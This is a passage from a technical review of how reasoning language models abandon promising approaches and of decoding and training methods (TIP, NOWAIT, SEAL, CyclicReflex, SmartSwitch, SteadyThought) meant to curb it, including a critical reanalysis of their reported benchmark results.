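The effect may also differ in size for reasoning in general. All 240 traces ended in wrong answers, so branches that misled the model are probably over-represented. In a trace that reached the right answer, a failed branch might have ruled something out or produced a result that the model used later, so deleting it could hurt. No version deleted an equally long stretch of successful reasoning, which would have shown how much of the gain came from shortening the text.

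### Other reasons why long traces fail

If length itself makes errors more likely, long traces with many switches will do badly whether or not the switches were premature. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) contrasts two explanations of why long traces go wrong, neither of which depends on the model having left a good approach. One is that the risk of error accumulates with each step. If every step has a 0.5% chance of an uncorrected mistake, a trace of 100 steps avoids such mistakes 61% of the time, but one of 325 steps does so only 20% of the time. The other explanation, which the paper favours, is a limit in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text.

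*Know When to Stop* (2026) compares right and wrong traces of similar length, drawn from 960 traces by the model Nemotron-4B on AIME 2024, 32 for each problem. Recomputed numbers and self-contradictions were more common in the wrong traces. Recomputing a number is re-checking rather than switching, so a wrong trace can contain many re-checks and still keep to one approach.

*TRACES* (2026) labels each reasoning step by type. On MATH500 problems, it finds that the order of step types varied more in traces that ended in wrong answers, and that these traces also looped more. A model that keeps abandoning approaches would probably produce this pattern, but so would one that can't find a workable approach.

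### Too little branching

Traces that end in wrong answers can also branch too little. In *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn traces into trees. The model summarised the main steps of the solution, then assigned each thought to one or more of them. A thought that returned to an earlier step started a new branch.

They then trained a graph neural network, which takes a network's structure as input, to predict from the tree whether the answer was correct. They tested five reasoning models on mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, so guessing would score 50%. Predictions from the trees were more accurate than predictions from length, by 5.6 percentage points on average. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, accuracy rose from 74.1% using length to 80.8% using the tree on mathematics,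 and from 60.0% to 72.4% on general knowledge.

Four patterns recurred in 100 wrong responses examined to see which shapes the network associated with error. Two involve too much activity, either many explorations or checks at a single point or many thoughts spent on one step. In the other two, the model does too little. It either follows a nearly straight path to a much later step or jumps several steps ahead without the reasoning in between.

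The network relied on these patterns, but they did not necessarily cause the wrong answers. The comparison also pools different problems, so difficulty could again explain part of the difference. Jiang and colleagues add that some traces with a sound structure still ended in a wrong answer because the model had misread the problem or miscalculated. Others had a poor structure but reached the right answer, sometimes because the model guessed or tried every possibility.

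Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, found a related pattern by representing reasoning traces as graphs, in which one step can draw on several earlier ones. They studied two distilled versions of R1 and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL, mainly on GPQA. Correct traces often contained an early planning step from which a moderate number of later steps branched out. Incorrect traces were more often straight chains without explicit planning, or had overloaded steps that combined many lines of reasoning.

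Their network also gave most weight to the first 20–25% of the steps when it correctly identified a right answer, and to the middle of the trace when it correctly identified a wrong one. They caution that this does not establish that the middle steps caused the error. The network's accuracy was also modest. For the smaller R1 model, it correctly predicted whether an answer was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 65.9% using length alone.

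Branching in these graphs differs from switching because a model can branch without abandoning anything, for example by dividing a counting problem into three cases and solving each. The results can therefore be consistent with those of Feng and colleagues, who counted only the steps in abandoned attempts. A good trace may branch early into parts it needs and then complete them, and a rule that discouraged every change of direction could suppress this branching along with premature switches.

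### Losing a correct answer

A model may also reach the right answer and then reason its way to a wrong one. To measure this, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, cut each trace at its line breaks and forced the model to answer at every cut. They recorded the first cut at which the forced answer was correct, and whether the model's own final answer was still correct.

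Most of their experiments used questions with images, but they also tested two models, Qwen3 and InternS1, on text alone:

| Model and test set | Accuracy with the full trace | Accuracy if stopped at the first correct point | Correct answer reached, then lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
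| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

The last column shows percentages of all responses, but as percentages of wrong responses, the figures are between 50% and 80%. So at least half of the wrong responses reached a point from which the model could give the right answer. Nobody could use this stopping rule in practice, because it requires knowing the answer in advance.

Some of these "correct" points are probably luck, since a single correct forced answer anywhere in the trace counts as reaching the solution. On a four-option question, ten independent guesses include the right answer 94% of the time, and Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged about 125 pieces. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky guesses should make the loss greater on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones, but it was greater on free-form questions (24% against 11% in the image tests).

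The high rates on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, support them. But Qwen3 also correctly answered 25% of the AIME 2025 problems with no reasoning. That is surprising for a hard competition, and the model may have seen some of the problems before. A remembered answer would count as one the model "reached" at the very start.

A stricter test gives lower figures. Li and colleagues studied logic puzzles and similar tasks, for which a program could check whether a trace contained a complete correct solution. Between 14.8% and 30.8% of Qwen3-8B's failing traces did, depending on the group of puzzles. The model therefore does lose solutions it has already written out, but only in a minority of its failures on these tasks.

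In the image tests, Caldarella and colleagues found that models lost correct answers more often when stopped early. They stopped a model once its forced answer had stayed the same for five steps. The average trace fell from 17.2 steps to 8.9, the share of responses that lost a correct answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4%, and accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Presumably some models had moved away from the right answer and would have come back to it if allowed to continue.

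Caldarella and colleagues did not count switches, so their results don't show how much of this is underthinking and how much is overthinking. If the model has already written the answer, further reasoning is harmful overthinking. But a forced answer can also be correct while a promising thought is still unfinished, and leaving the thought at that point would be underthinking. Another model classified 4,842 of the losses in the image tests, and attributed most to misreading the image or to faulty logic, such as changing the answer without a reason. Calculation errors were rarely the main cause.

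### Newer models

Even the studies published in 2026 mostly used models from 2025, such as Qwen3 and the distilled versions of R1. No known study has measured the link between switching and error in open-weight models released in 2026.

The older results may not apply to newer models, since reasoning models already differed from one another in 2025. Jiang and colleagues compared reasoning traces on mathematics and found that those from QwQ-32B and R1 had similar tree structures, while those from xAI's Grok 3 mini and ByteDance's Seed-1.5-Thinking-pro were more linear, with fewer changes of thought.

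## Suppressing switch words while the model generates

If switching thoughts too early causes wrong answers, the most direct remedy is to make the words that begin a switch less likely. Software can do this without retraining, by lowering those words' logits before the model samples each token. Wang and colleagues proposed such a method, the thought switching penalty (TIP), in the paper that introduced underthinking. The idea came from machine translation, where a coverage penalty makes a program less likely to translate some words twice and leave others out.

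### How the penalty works

TIP needs a list of switch markers, written V̂, and two settings. The strength α is the amount subtracted from a marker's logit, and the duration β is the number of tokens for which the penalty lasts after a thought begins:

$$z'_{t,v} = z_{t,v} - \alpha \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[v \in \hat{V}\right] \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[t - \Psi < \beta\right]$$

Here Ψ is the position at which the current thought began, and each bracketed term equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. For the next β tokens, the software subtracts α from the logit of every marker, then applies the softmax and draws a token as usual. After that, the model can switch without penalty, but switching begins a new thought and restarts the penalty. No second model judges the trace during generation, so the software presumably treats every marker as the start of a new thought.

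Suppose α is 3 and the next token would be "Alternatively" with probability 0.30. The odds are 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. Subtracting 3 from the logit divides the odds by e³, which is about 20, so the probability falls to about 0.02 and the other tokens share the difference. The model can still switch when it strongly favors doing so, since a marker with a probability of 0.95 would only fall to about 0.49. With α at 20, the odds fall by a factor of almost 500 million, which effectively bans the marker.

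The penalty's effect compounds over a thought. If the model would otherwise have a 30% chance of switching at each of ten points in a thought, the penalty raises the chance that it gets past all ten from 3% to 81%.

### Choosing the settings

Wang and colleagues tuned TIP with QwQ-32B-Preview on the 60 AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. The table gives pass@1 in per cent for each combination they report.

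| | β = 300 | β = 400 | β = 500 | β = 600 | β = 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 3 | 35.2 | 39.3 | 38.5 | 39.8 | 37.1 |
| α = 5 | 37.0 | 37.1 | 38.7 | 39.4 | 39.4 |
| α = 10 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 39.1 | 38.0 | 39.0 |
| α = 20 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 39.2 | 38.0 | 38.3 |

They used α = 3 and β = 600, which had the highest score, for all later tests. They also interpreted the grid as showing that a stronger penalty helps up to a point, and that a long penalty hurts performance when it is also strong.

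The grid only weakly supports either reading. Apart from the 35.2% in the first cell, every score lies between 37.0% and 39.8%. If each score comes from 32 attempts per problem, as in the later tests, its standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) could be as much as 1.1 points, and most of the differences between cells could be due to chance. TIP therefore seems fairly insensitive to its settings, at least within this range. The grid has no entry without a penalty, so it doesn't show whether TIP helped on these 60 problems.

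### What TIP changed

Accuracy rose in all five comparisons on the test sets. In the table, "gap" is the average number of tokens between markers.

| Model and test set | Pass@1 | Markers per response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH500-Hard | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 | 446 → 518 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 | 357 → 433 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 | 460 → 516 |
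| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 | 820 → 1,018 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 | 580 → 942 |

In the table, the largest drops in markers did not come with the largest gains in accuracy, although they should have if TIP works by preventing switches. QwQ gained 5.8 points on AIME 2024 with 14% fewer markers, but only 1.5 points on GPQA with 65% fewer. R1 gained one point with less than half its original markers. Perhaps switches on AIME problems were more often premature, so preventing a few of them helped more. The marker counts can't confirm this, because they don't show which switches the penalty removed.

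The gaps between markers are also odd. On GPQA, nearly two-thirds of the markers disappeared, but the average gap grew by only a fifth. Either the responses became much shorter or the remaining markers were bunched together, but Wang and colleagues do not report response lengths. On AIME, QwQ's average gap under TIP was still below the penalty's 600-token duration, so QwQ must have produced many of its markers while the penalty was active.

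Wang and colleagues also report lower underthinking scores. QwQ's weighted score on AIME 2024 fell from 40.6 to 35.8, but after correcting for the error rate, it fell only from about 66 to 64. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from QwQ giving fewer wrong responses, and the remaining wrong responses showed almost as much underthinking as before.

### What thirty problems can resolve

AIME 2024, the test set with the largest gain, has 30 problems. Each score averages 32 attempts per problem, or 960 in total, so the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most about 2.2 points. QwQ's gain of 5.8 points is more than two and a half times that, so it is unlikely to be sampling luck. The 2.7-point gain for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is less certain, and R1's one-point gain could easily be chance. All five changes were gains, which is some evidence of a real effect, although three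 of them come from the same 30 problems.

More attempts per problem can't make up for testing on only 30 problems. A gain of 5.8 points is equivalent to fewer than two problems going from never solved to always solved. QwQ's pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, rose from 62.7% to 74.0%, equivalent to more than three problems, which suggests that a large part of the gain came from a few problems QwQ had rarely or never solved before. On 30 different problems, the gain might be twice as large or absent. The experiment shows that TIP helped QwQ on this examination, but it gives only a rough idea of how much TIP would help on competition mathematics in general.

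### Asking for persistence, and voting

A simpler idea is to ask the model to persist. Wang and colleagues prompted DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not to give up halfway. On AIME 2024, its markers fell from 13.8 to 12.0 per response, but its accuracy slipped from 73.8% to 72.4% and the gap between markers shrank from 580 tokens to 520. The prompt was a poor test of the idea because it also asked for concise solutions and brief responses, which would have left the model less room to develop its ideas if it complied.

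TIP can also be combined with self-consistency, which samples several responses and submits the most common answer. On AIME 2024, QwQ scored 43.7% without TIP and 51.4% with it when using four samples, and 44.6% and 53.9% when using 16. A single response with TIP was about as accurate (44.1%) as a vote among four responses without it, which took roughly four times as much computation to generate.

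For stronger models, choosing among several responses raised scores far more than TIP did. R1's score rose from about 74% to 83.2% when the software submitted the shortest of 16 responses, a method called laconic decoding. Adding TIP brought it to 83.3%. If short responses are often those in which the model stayed with a workable approach, as the failed-step results suggest, choosing the shortest may already provide most of TIP's benefit.

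### Blocking reflection words altogether

TIP discourages switch markers for a while, whereas NOWAIT blocks a much longer list of words for the whole trace. A different group from TIP's, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), designed NOWAIT to reduce overthinking and described it in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. To build the list, they ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025 and collected the words that most often marked its reflections. The list includes "alternatively" and "another", but also "wait", "check", "verify", "but", "now" and "any", so it covers re-checking and ordinary connecting words as well as switches. For each model, they then found every vocabulary token containing one of these words, removed false matches by hand (such as "Ohio" for "oh"), and set the logits of the rest to a large negative number.

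On three sets of competition problems, NOWAIT shortened the traces of three large models by 13% to 31%. Accuracy rose in five of the nine comparisons and fell in four, with changes from −2.7 to +6 points. Part of the gains may come from the token limit. Any response that reached 32,768 tokens without finishing counted as wrong, so shortening responses can raise accuracy just by letting more of them finish.

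Results on QwQ-32B-Preview allow a rough comparison between NOWAIT and TIP. With NOWAIT, the model's traces on AIME 2024 were 36% shorter and its accuracy stayed at 42.0%. This fits NOWAIT's purpose of saving computation.

Suppressing switch words lowered the scores of three smaller Qwen3 models by more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. These models had learned to reason by distillation, which means they trained on a larger model's outputs. Qwen3-32B, which had been through reinforcement learning itself, lost little. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that distilled models depend on switch words to structure their reasoning, and that without them they fail to check their work on hard problems. The difference in size could also be part of the explanation.

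A milder penalty may do less damage. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, lowered the logits of eight words and phrases, including "wait", "alternatively" and "but", in the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. Responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with very little loss of accuracy at any of five levels of difficulty. They also found that inserting a single "wait" made further uses of the word around a hundred times more likely over the next 20 positions. If other switch markers also make their own repetition more likely, preventing one early in a trace could prevent several later, but they tested this effect only for "wait".

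### Shifting the model's internal state

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, left the word probabilities alone and changed the computation that produces them. While a model processes text, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. SEAL first collects sample responses and sorts their parts into execution (carrying out a step), reflection (checking) and transition (changing approach). It then computes a vector *S* that points from the hidden states of reflection and transition towards those of execution. During generation, the software adds a multiple of this vector to the hidden state *H*:

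$$\tilde{H} = H + \lambda S$$

where λ sets the strength of the push. The model then becomes more likely to carry on with the step in hand, whichever words it might have used to leave it.

*SEAL* also tested logit penalties on transition words and reflection words separately, so switching can be compared with re-checking. The table gives accuracy and average tokens on MATH500 for two distilled versions of R1.

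| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 67.0%, 4,526 tokens | 85.8%, 3,389 tokens |
| Penalty on transition words | 68.2%, 3,660 tokens | 86.2%, 3,264 tokens |
| Penalty on reflection words | 75.0%, 4,416 tokens | 88.2%, 2,905 tokens |
| Penalty on both | 76.6%, 3,340 tokens | 87.4%, 2,807 tokens |
| SEAL | 78.0%, 3,154 tokens | 89.4%, 2,661 tokens |

Penalising reflection words raised accuracy by 8.0 and 2.4 points, while penalising transition words, the ones closest to switch markers, barely raised it. The contrast was similar on the harder MATH500 problems, where penalising only transition words lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 0.4 points. Excessive re-checking therefore seems to have hurt these models' accuracy more than excessive switching did, and a method that suppresses both kinds of word can improve accuracy without reducing underthinking much. SEAL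 raised QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy by 0.6 points on the whole set but lowered it by 1.1 points on the hard problems.

The large gain for the 1.5B model warrants some caution. *SEAL* reported that the model scored 67.0% without intervention, but Peng and colleagues later measured 82.0% on the same problems and found that SEAL raised this only to 82.6%. The two teams presumably used different generation settings. Under the later settings, the model already solved most of the problems that SEAL had appeared to help with.

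### Varying the pressure over time

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CyclicReflex*, argue that a model can reflect too little as well as too much. Their method alternately encourages and discourages words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", by adding a correction that rises and falls in a triangular wave:

$$\delta(t) = A\left|4\cdot\frac{(t - C/4) \bmod C}{C} - 2\right| - A$$

*A* is the height of the wave and *C* is its length in tokens. With *C* = 600, the correction starts at zero, reaches +*A* at token 150, returns to zero at token 300, reaches −*A* at token 450 and returns to zero at token 600. If *A* is 5, the top of the wave raises a word's probability from 0.02 to about 0.75, and the bottom lowers a probability of 0.30 to about 0.003. Because the correction depends only on the token count, it may encourage a switch in the middle of a calculation or discourage one at a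 dead end.

CyclicReflex had the best accuracy on all four mathematics sets for three distilled versions of R1. On AIME 2024, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 42% with ordinary generation, 47% with TIP and 53% with CyclicReflex. But Fan and colleagues tuned *A* and *C* on the same test sets they report results on, which favours any method with adjustable settings. Their AIME scores for CyclicReflex also all match a whole number of problems out of 30, which is consistent with one attempt per problem.

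Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 15 problems in a set of 30, and always gets the same result on the other 15. If someone tries 20 settings that have no effect, with one attempt per problem for each, the best setting will beat the average by about three and a half problems, or 12 percentage points. The gains on AIME are smaller than that. Fan and colleagues searched over TIP's settings as well, which makes the comparison between the two methods fairer, but neither score is a good estimate of performance on new problems.

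Their version of TIP also seems to differ from the original. Its penalty ends at a fixed position in the trace, between token 100 and token 1,000, while the penalty in Wang and colleagues' formula restarts with every thought. Their version also penalizes "wait" and "but". A poor result for this version is therefore only indirect evidence about the original TIP.

One control experiment, on the 7-billion-parameter model, is more revealing than the main result. With a correction that always encouraged reflection words, the model scored 40% on AIME 2024 and 33% on AIME 2025, compared with 43% and 30% under the version of TIP that always discouraged them. Each method solved 22 of the 60 problems, about as many as ordinary generation. On problems this hard, pushing a small model in either direction seems to have made no overall difference detectable with 60 problems.

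### A comparison by another team

Peng and colleagues compared TIP, NOWAIT and SEAL on four models and four test sets: MATH500, AIME 2024, GSM8K (primary-school word problems) and LiveCode (programming problems). They were promoting their own method but had no obvious stake in how the other three ranked. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, followed by the change in average length.

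| Model | TIP | NOWAIT | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +0.50, −1.3% | −2.98, −42.4% | −1.13, −20.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.75, −1.2% | +0.87, −22.2% | +2.35, −9.2% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1.20, −0.1% | −3.85, −25.5% | +1.07, −1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.05, +0.8% | +0.80, −17.7% | +2.75, −10.0% |

TIP never lowered the average, but its gains were small and it hardly changed the length of responses. Its largest gain, for Qwen3-8B, came mostly from programming, where accuracy rose from 71.8% to 81.1%. On the three mathematics sets alone, TIP lowered that model's average by about 0.8 points. NOWAIT and SEAL raised the programming score to 80.3% and 83.4%. The score without intervention may have been unusually low, since it is surprising that three such different methods all helped so much, especially TIP, given its small effect on length.

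AIME 2024 is where TIP had looked best in Wang and colleagues' tests:

| Model | No intervention | TIP | NOWAIT | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.5% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 58.3% | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4% | 62.5% | 49.2% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 73.3% |

TIP raised the scores of three of the four models and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 62.1% to 58.3%. With eight attempts per problem, the standard error of a difference can be as large as 4.5 points, so none of these changes means much individually. Peng and colleagues also don't state which values of α and β they used, and they cut responses off at 14,336 tokens, not far above Qwen3-8B's average of about 10,900. A penalty that makes a model spend longer on each thought may work less well under such a tight limit. Even so, none of the four models showed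 a gain like QwQ's 5.8 points. That gain may have depended on using QwQ-32B-Preview, an early model that switched thoughts very often.

NOWAIT's results fit the earlier finding about distilled models. The three smaller models, all distilled, lost between 5 and 11 points on AIME 2024, while Qwen3-32B lost none.

SEAL performed badly outside mathematics and programming. Peng and colleagues tested two of the models on long puzzle stories, commonsense questions and medical examination questions. Under SEAL, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 72.8% to 35.5%, and its medical score fell from 79.9% to 24.8%, about the same as guessing among four options. Its responses were only 11% shorter, so the model still reasoned at length but reached far fewer correct answers. SEAL's original vector came from mathematics problems. If Peng and colleagues used a similar one, applying it to medical cases may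 disrupt more than the model's reflection. TIP and NOWAIT changed average accuracy on these questions by less than one percentage point.

### Good switches and bad ones

None of these methods checks whether the thought the model is about to leave could still work. TIP's rule depends on the word and the number of tokens since the thought began, and NOWAIT's depends only on the word. SEAL pushes the model towards execution everywhere, and CyclicReflex follows its wave. They all therefore discourage the model from leaving a dead end as much as from leaving a good idea.

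In Li and colleagues' puzzle study, about half of the switches identified by marker words were justified. If competition mathematics is at all similar, a penalty that removes half of a model's switches removes about as many justified ones as premature ones. The penalty can still help on balance, because leaving a good approach may mean missing the answer, while staying on a bad one wastes tokens. TIP limits that waste by lifting the penalty after 600 tokens, whereas NOWAIT never lifts its ban.

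In the earlier hypothetical, 30% of the model's approaches would work if finished, but it finishes only 10% of the good ones it starts. With 24 attempts, it succeeds 52% of the time. A penalty that doubles the time it spends on each approach would leave room for 12 attempts. If the model then finishes 30% of its good approaches, its success rate rises to 68%, but if it finishes only 15%, the rate drops to 42%. The same penalty can therefore help one model and hurt another, depending on how often staying longer with an approach leads to a finished solution.

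Fan and colleagues sorted a 7-billion-parameter model's responses to MATH500 into three groups by length and number of reflection words, with accuracies of 92%, 71% and 21%. Their version of the TIP penalty raised accuracy in the least accurate group and lowered it in the other two. In one problem from the middle group, about seating people in a circle, the model without the penalty wrote "Wait", corrected itself and reached the right answer after 32 reflection words. With the penalty, it wrote 11 and got the answer wrong.

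They also tested whether the model could recover from its own mistakes. They took 50 MATH500 problems that the model had answered wrongly, gave it the first 25%, the first 50% or all of its faulty trace, and had it answer again five times. The model recovered less often with the penalty than without it. One trace contained the false claim that the digits of 97 add up to 8. To correct a claim like that, the model has to go back over what it has written, and the penalty makes it less likely to generate the words that usually begin such a check.

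A model can also reflect or switch thoughts without using the suppressed words. When Wang, Feng and colleagues blocked the reflection words in Qwen3-32B, the model still used other words to discard a false root and check its solution in both original equations. This was useful because it kept the necessary checks and dropped the repetitive ones. But a model under TIP can also abandon a good approach by writing "Let me think about the coordinates", and the penalty will have no effect. To tell these cases apart, a method has to estimate, before it intervenes, whether the current thought can still reach the answer. SmartSwitch tries to do this during generation, and SteadyThought tries to do it when collecting training examples.

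## Keeping the model on a thought only when it looks promising

SmartSwitch, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2025, uses a second model to score each thought when the reasoning model leaves it. SteadyThought, which Peng and colleagues published in October 2026, has the model finish thoughts it had abandoned and uses those that reach the right answer as training examples. Each method is limited by how well it can tell a promising thought from a poor one.

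### Scoring a thought as the model leaves it

SmartSwitch needs no training and runs alongside ordinary generation:

1. The software watches for a switch marker. Its list contains "alternatively" and phrases such as "let me try another approach", but not "wait" on its own, so most re-checks don't trigger it.
2. When a marker appears, the software takes the text before it as the thought, and splits that text at paragraph breaks if it is longer than 200 tokens.
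3. A process reward model, which is a separate model that scores intermediate steps of reasoning, scores each piece. The score of the last piece counts as the score of the thought.
4. If the score is above 0.7, the software rolls the text back to just before the marker. It then inserts a few sentences that begin "Wait, this seems like a promising idea" and urge the model to explore the direction thoroughly.
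5. If the score is lower, the model carries on with its new thought.

The software intervenes at most three times per problem. The scorer, Universal-PRM-7B, has 7 billion parameters and accepts up to 32,768 tokens, enough for most full traces. It has no access to the correct answer.

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a geometry problem from AIME 2025 about arcs on the circle through the midpoints of a triangle's sides. QwQ-32B wrote in its first thought that the properties of the nine-point circle might help, then wrote "Alternatively" and tried coordinates. It produced 126 thoughts in 31,812 tokens and gave the wrong answer, 180. With SmartSwitch, the scorer rated the first thought 0.711, the software sent the model back to it, and the model reached the correct answer, 336, in 22,580 tokens.

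A second example is less convincing because the model made an ordinary mistake after finding everything it needed. The problem asks how many values 2·3·4·5 + 1 can take when parentheses are inserted, and the answer is 4. Without SmartSwitch, the model wrote 198 thoughts and answered 5. Its final solution listed the four correct values but added a fifth, (2·3·4 + 1)·5, which requires moving the 1.

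### Accuracy, length and time

Zhang and colleagues tested SmartSwitch on four distilled versions of R1 and on QwQ-32B. The last two columns are for AIME 2024, and the times include running the scorer.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens per response | Minutes per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9% → 40.0% | 20.0% → 36.7% | 14,974 → 13,487 | 3.23 → 2.14 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5% → 66.7% | 30.0% → 53.3% | 14,663 → 14,240 | 3.31 → 2.14 |
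| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7% → 76.7% | 43.3% → 53.3% | 14,129 → 14,480 | 2.57 → 2.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6% → 76.7% | 46.7% → 66.7% | 15,375 → 13,188 | 4.87 → 3.91 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% → 86.7% | 63.3% → 73.3% | 16,924 → 15,940 | 5.77 → 4.97 |

These gains are far larger than those from any switching penalty. For the 1.5B model on AIME 2024, Zhang and colleagues report 31.3% with TIP and 29.0% with a prompt to explore thoroughly. On MATH500, where the models already did well, SmartSwitch added 0.6 to 2.0 points.

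The time savings are hard to explain. With SmartSwitch, the 14B model wrote slightly more tokens and the software also had to run a scorer, yet each problem took 19% less time. The 1.5B and 7B models have identical times with SmartSwitch on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 (2.30 minutes on AIME 2025), although the 7B model is nearly five times the size. Perhaps the two conditions ran with different software settings, or a figure was copied by mistake.

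### Scores that look like single attempts

Zhang and colleagues state that every accuracy score is an average over 32 responses per problem. With 30 problems, such an average can be any multiple of 1/960, and only one in 32 of those is also a multiple of 1/30. Yet all ten AIME scores with SmartSwitch are multiples of 1/30 (for example, 40.0% is 12 problems out of 30, and 66.7% is 20). If each possible value were equally likely, the chance of this would be about one in 10<sup>15</sup>.

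The average response lengths show the same pattern. All ten, to the two decimals given, equal a whole number of tokens divided by 30, as they would with one response to each problem. The simplest explanation is that the scores with SmartSwitch come from one attempt per problem. Another possibility is that the 32 attempts were identical. The paper mentions using "a fixed random seed" for the 32 generations, and a program that starts from the same seed each time draws the same tokens.

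The scores without SmartSwitch are also multiples of 1/30 on AIME 2025, but not on AIME 2024. The AIME 2024 comparison therefore seems to be between an average over many attempts without SmartSwitch and a single attempt with it.

Scores on a test this small vary a lot from run to run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran the same models repeatedly with different seeds, and they recommend at least ten runs for AIME. Over ten runs on AIME 2024, the 1.5B model averaged 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and the 7B model averaged 52.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3. SmartSwitch's gains of about 11 points for these two models are therefore around twice the standard deviation of a single run.

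On AIME 2025, part of the gain comes from low starting scores. Zhang and colleagues report 30.0% for the 7B model without SmartSwitch, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 39.0%. For the 32B model, Zhang and colleagues report 46.7%, while Lu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Retro-Search*, measured 57.3% over five runs. Against these averages, the gain shrinks from 23 points to about 14 for the 7B model and from 20 to about 9 for the 32B model. Both are still gains, and all ten changes are in the same direction, so bad luck in the starting scores can't fully explain them.

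### One threshold and one scorer

Zhang and colleagues compared alternative settings for SmartSwitch on the same test sets they used for their reported results. Of these settings, the threshold matters most. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 for the four distilled models, listed by size, and for QwQ-32B.

| Threshold | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28.9% | 55.5% | 69.7% | 72.6% | 79.5% |
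| 0.68 | 30.0% | 53.3% | 66.7% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.69 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| 0.70 | 40.0% | 66.7% | 76.7% | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| 0.71 | 30.0% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 63.3% | 73.3% |

With the threshold set to 0.70, the five models average 69.4%, about 8 points more than without SmartSwitch. At 0.69 or 0.71, they average 56.0%, about 5 points less than without it. If SmartSwitch worked by recognising promising thoughts, its results should change gradually as the threshold moves, but a shift of 0.01 in either direction turns the gain into a loss.

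Crowded scores could explain some of the sensitivity. In the worked examples, the software intervened at scores such as 0.705, 0.707, 0.708 and 0.712, so raising the threshold to 0.71 would have prevented most of those interventions. But if the scores are usually this close together, the scorer barely distinguishes one thought from another. It is also odd that each model's result was exactly the same at a threshold of 0.69 as at 0.71. The two thresholds can't have led to identical interventions, because a threshold of 0.70 would then have led to the same interventions and the same results, but its results were different.

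Chance doesn't explain the pattern well either. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a method for training models on their own outputs, reports that two single runs on AIME can differ by up to 15 points. But the 7B model's score changed by 23 points, and all five models did best at the same threshold. Measuring how much SmartSwitch helps would require a new experiment, with 32 separate attempts per problem and a threshold fixed in advance.

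The choice of scorer matters almost as much. The 1.5B model scored 36.7% on AIME 2025 with Universal-PRM-7B, but between 21.1% and 24.8% with three other process reward models, close to the 22.3% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured for it with no intervention. One of those three has 72 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Universal-PRM-7B. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of Universal-PRM-7B's advantage to its ability to read long traces, which many other scorers lack.

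Intervening at every switch, up to the same limit of three, gave a score of 18.9%, compared with 20.0% without intervention. This supports being selective, since merely telling the model to persist gained nothing, but the difference is too small to show that indiscriminate persistence does harm.

Even a good process reward model may not identify which thoughts are promising. Many of these models are trained to score whether a step is correct, and a correct step may not help solve the problem. In the invented trace about 1/x + 1/y = 1/12, the first thought tries x = y and correctly finds the pair (24, 24). It might well score highly because it contains no error, but further work on it would not count the other pairs.

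### Letting the model finish what it dropped

SteadyThought uses forced continuation instead of a scorer: the model must finish a single thought with switch words blocked. Peng and colleagues applied this test to the traces each model wrote for Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, and kept the thoughts that led to a correct answer.

Each thought they kept gives a pair of continuations. The preferred one is the forced continuation, in which the model stays with the thought and solves the problem, and the rejected one is everything the model originally wrote after that thought. For each model, they obtained about 1,800 to 2,100 pairs from 1,051 responses, which contained 13,000 to 16,000 thoughts. Roughly one thought in eight passed the test and was short enough to use.

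Training then makes the preferred continuation more probable than the rejected one by minimising this loss:
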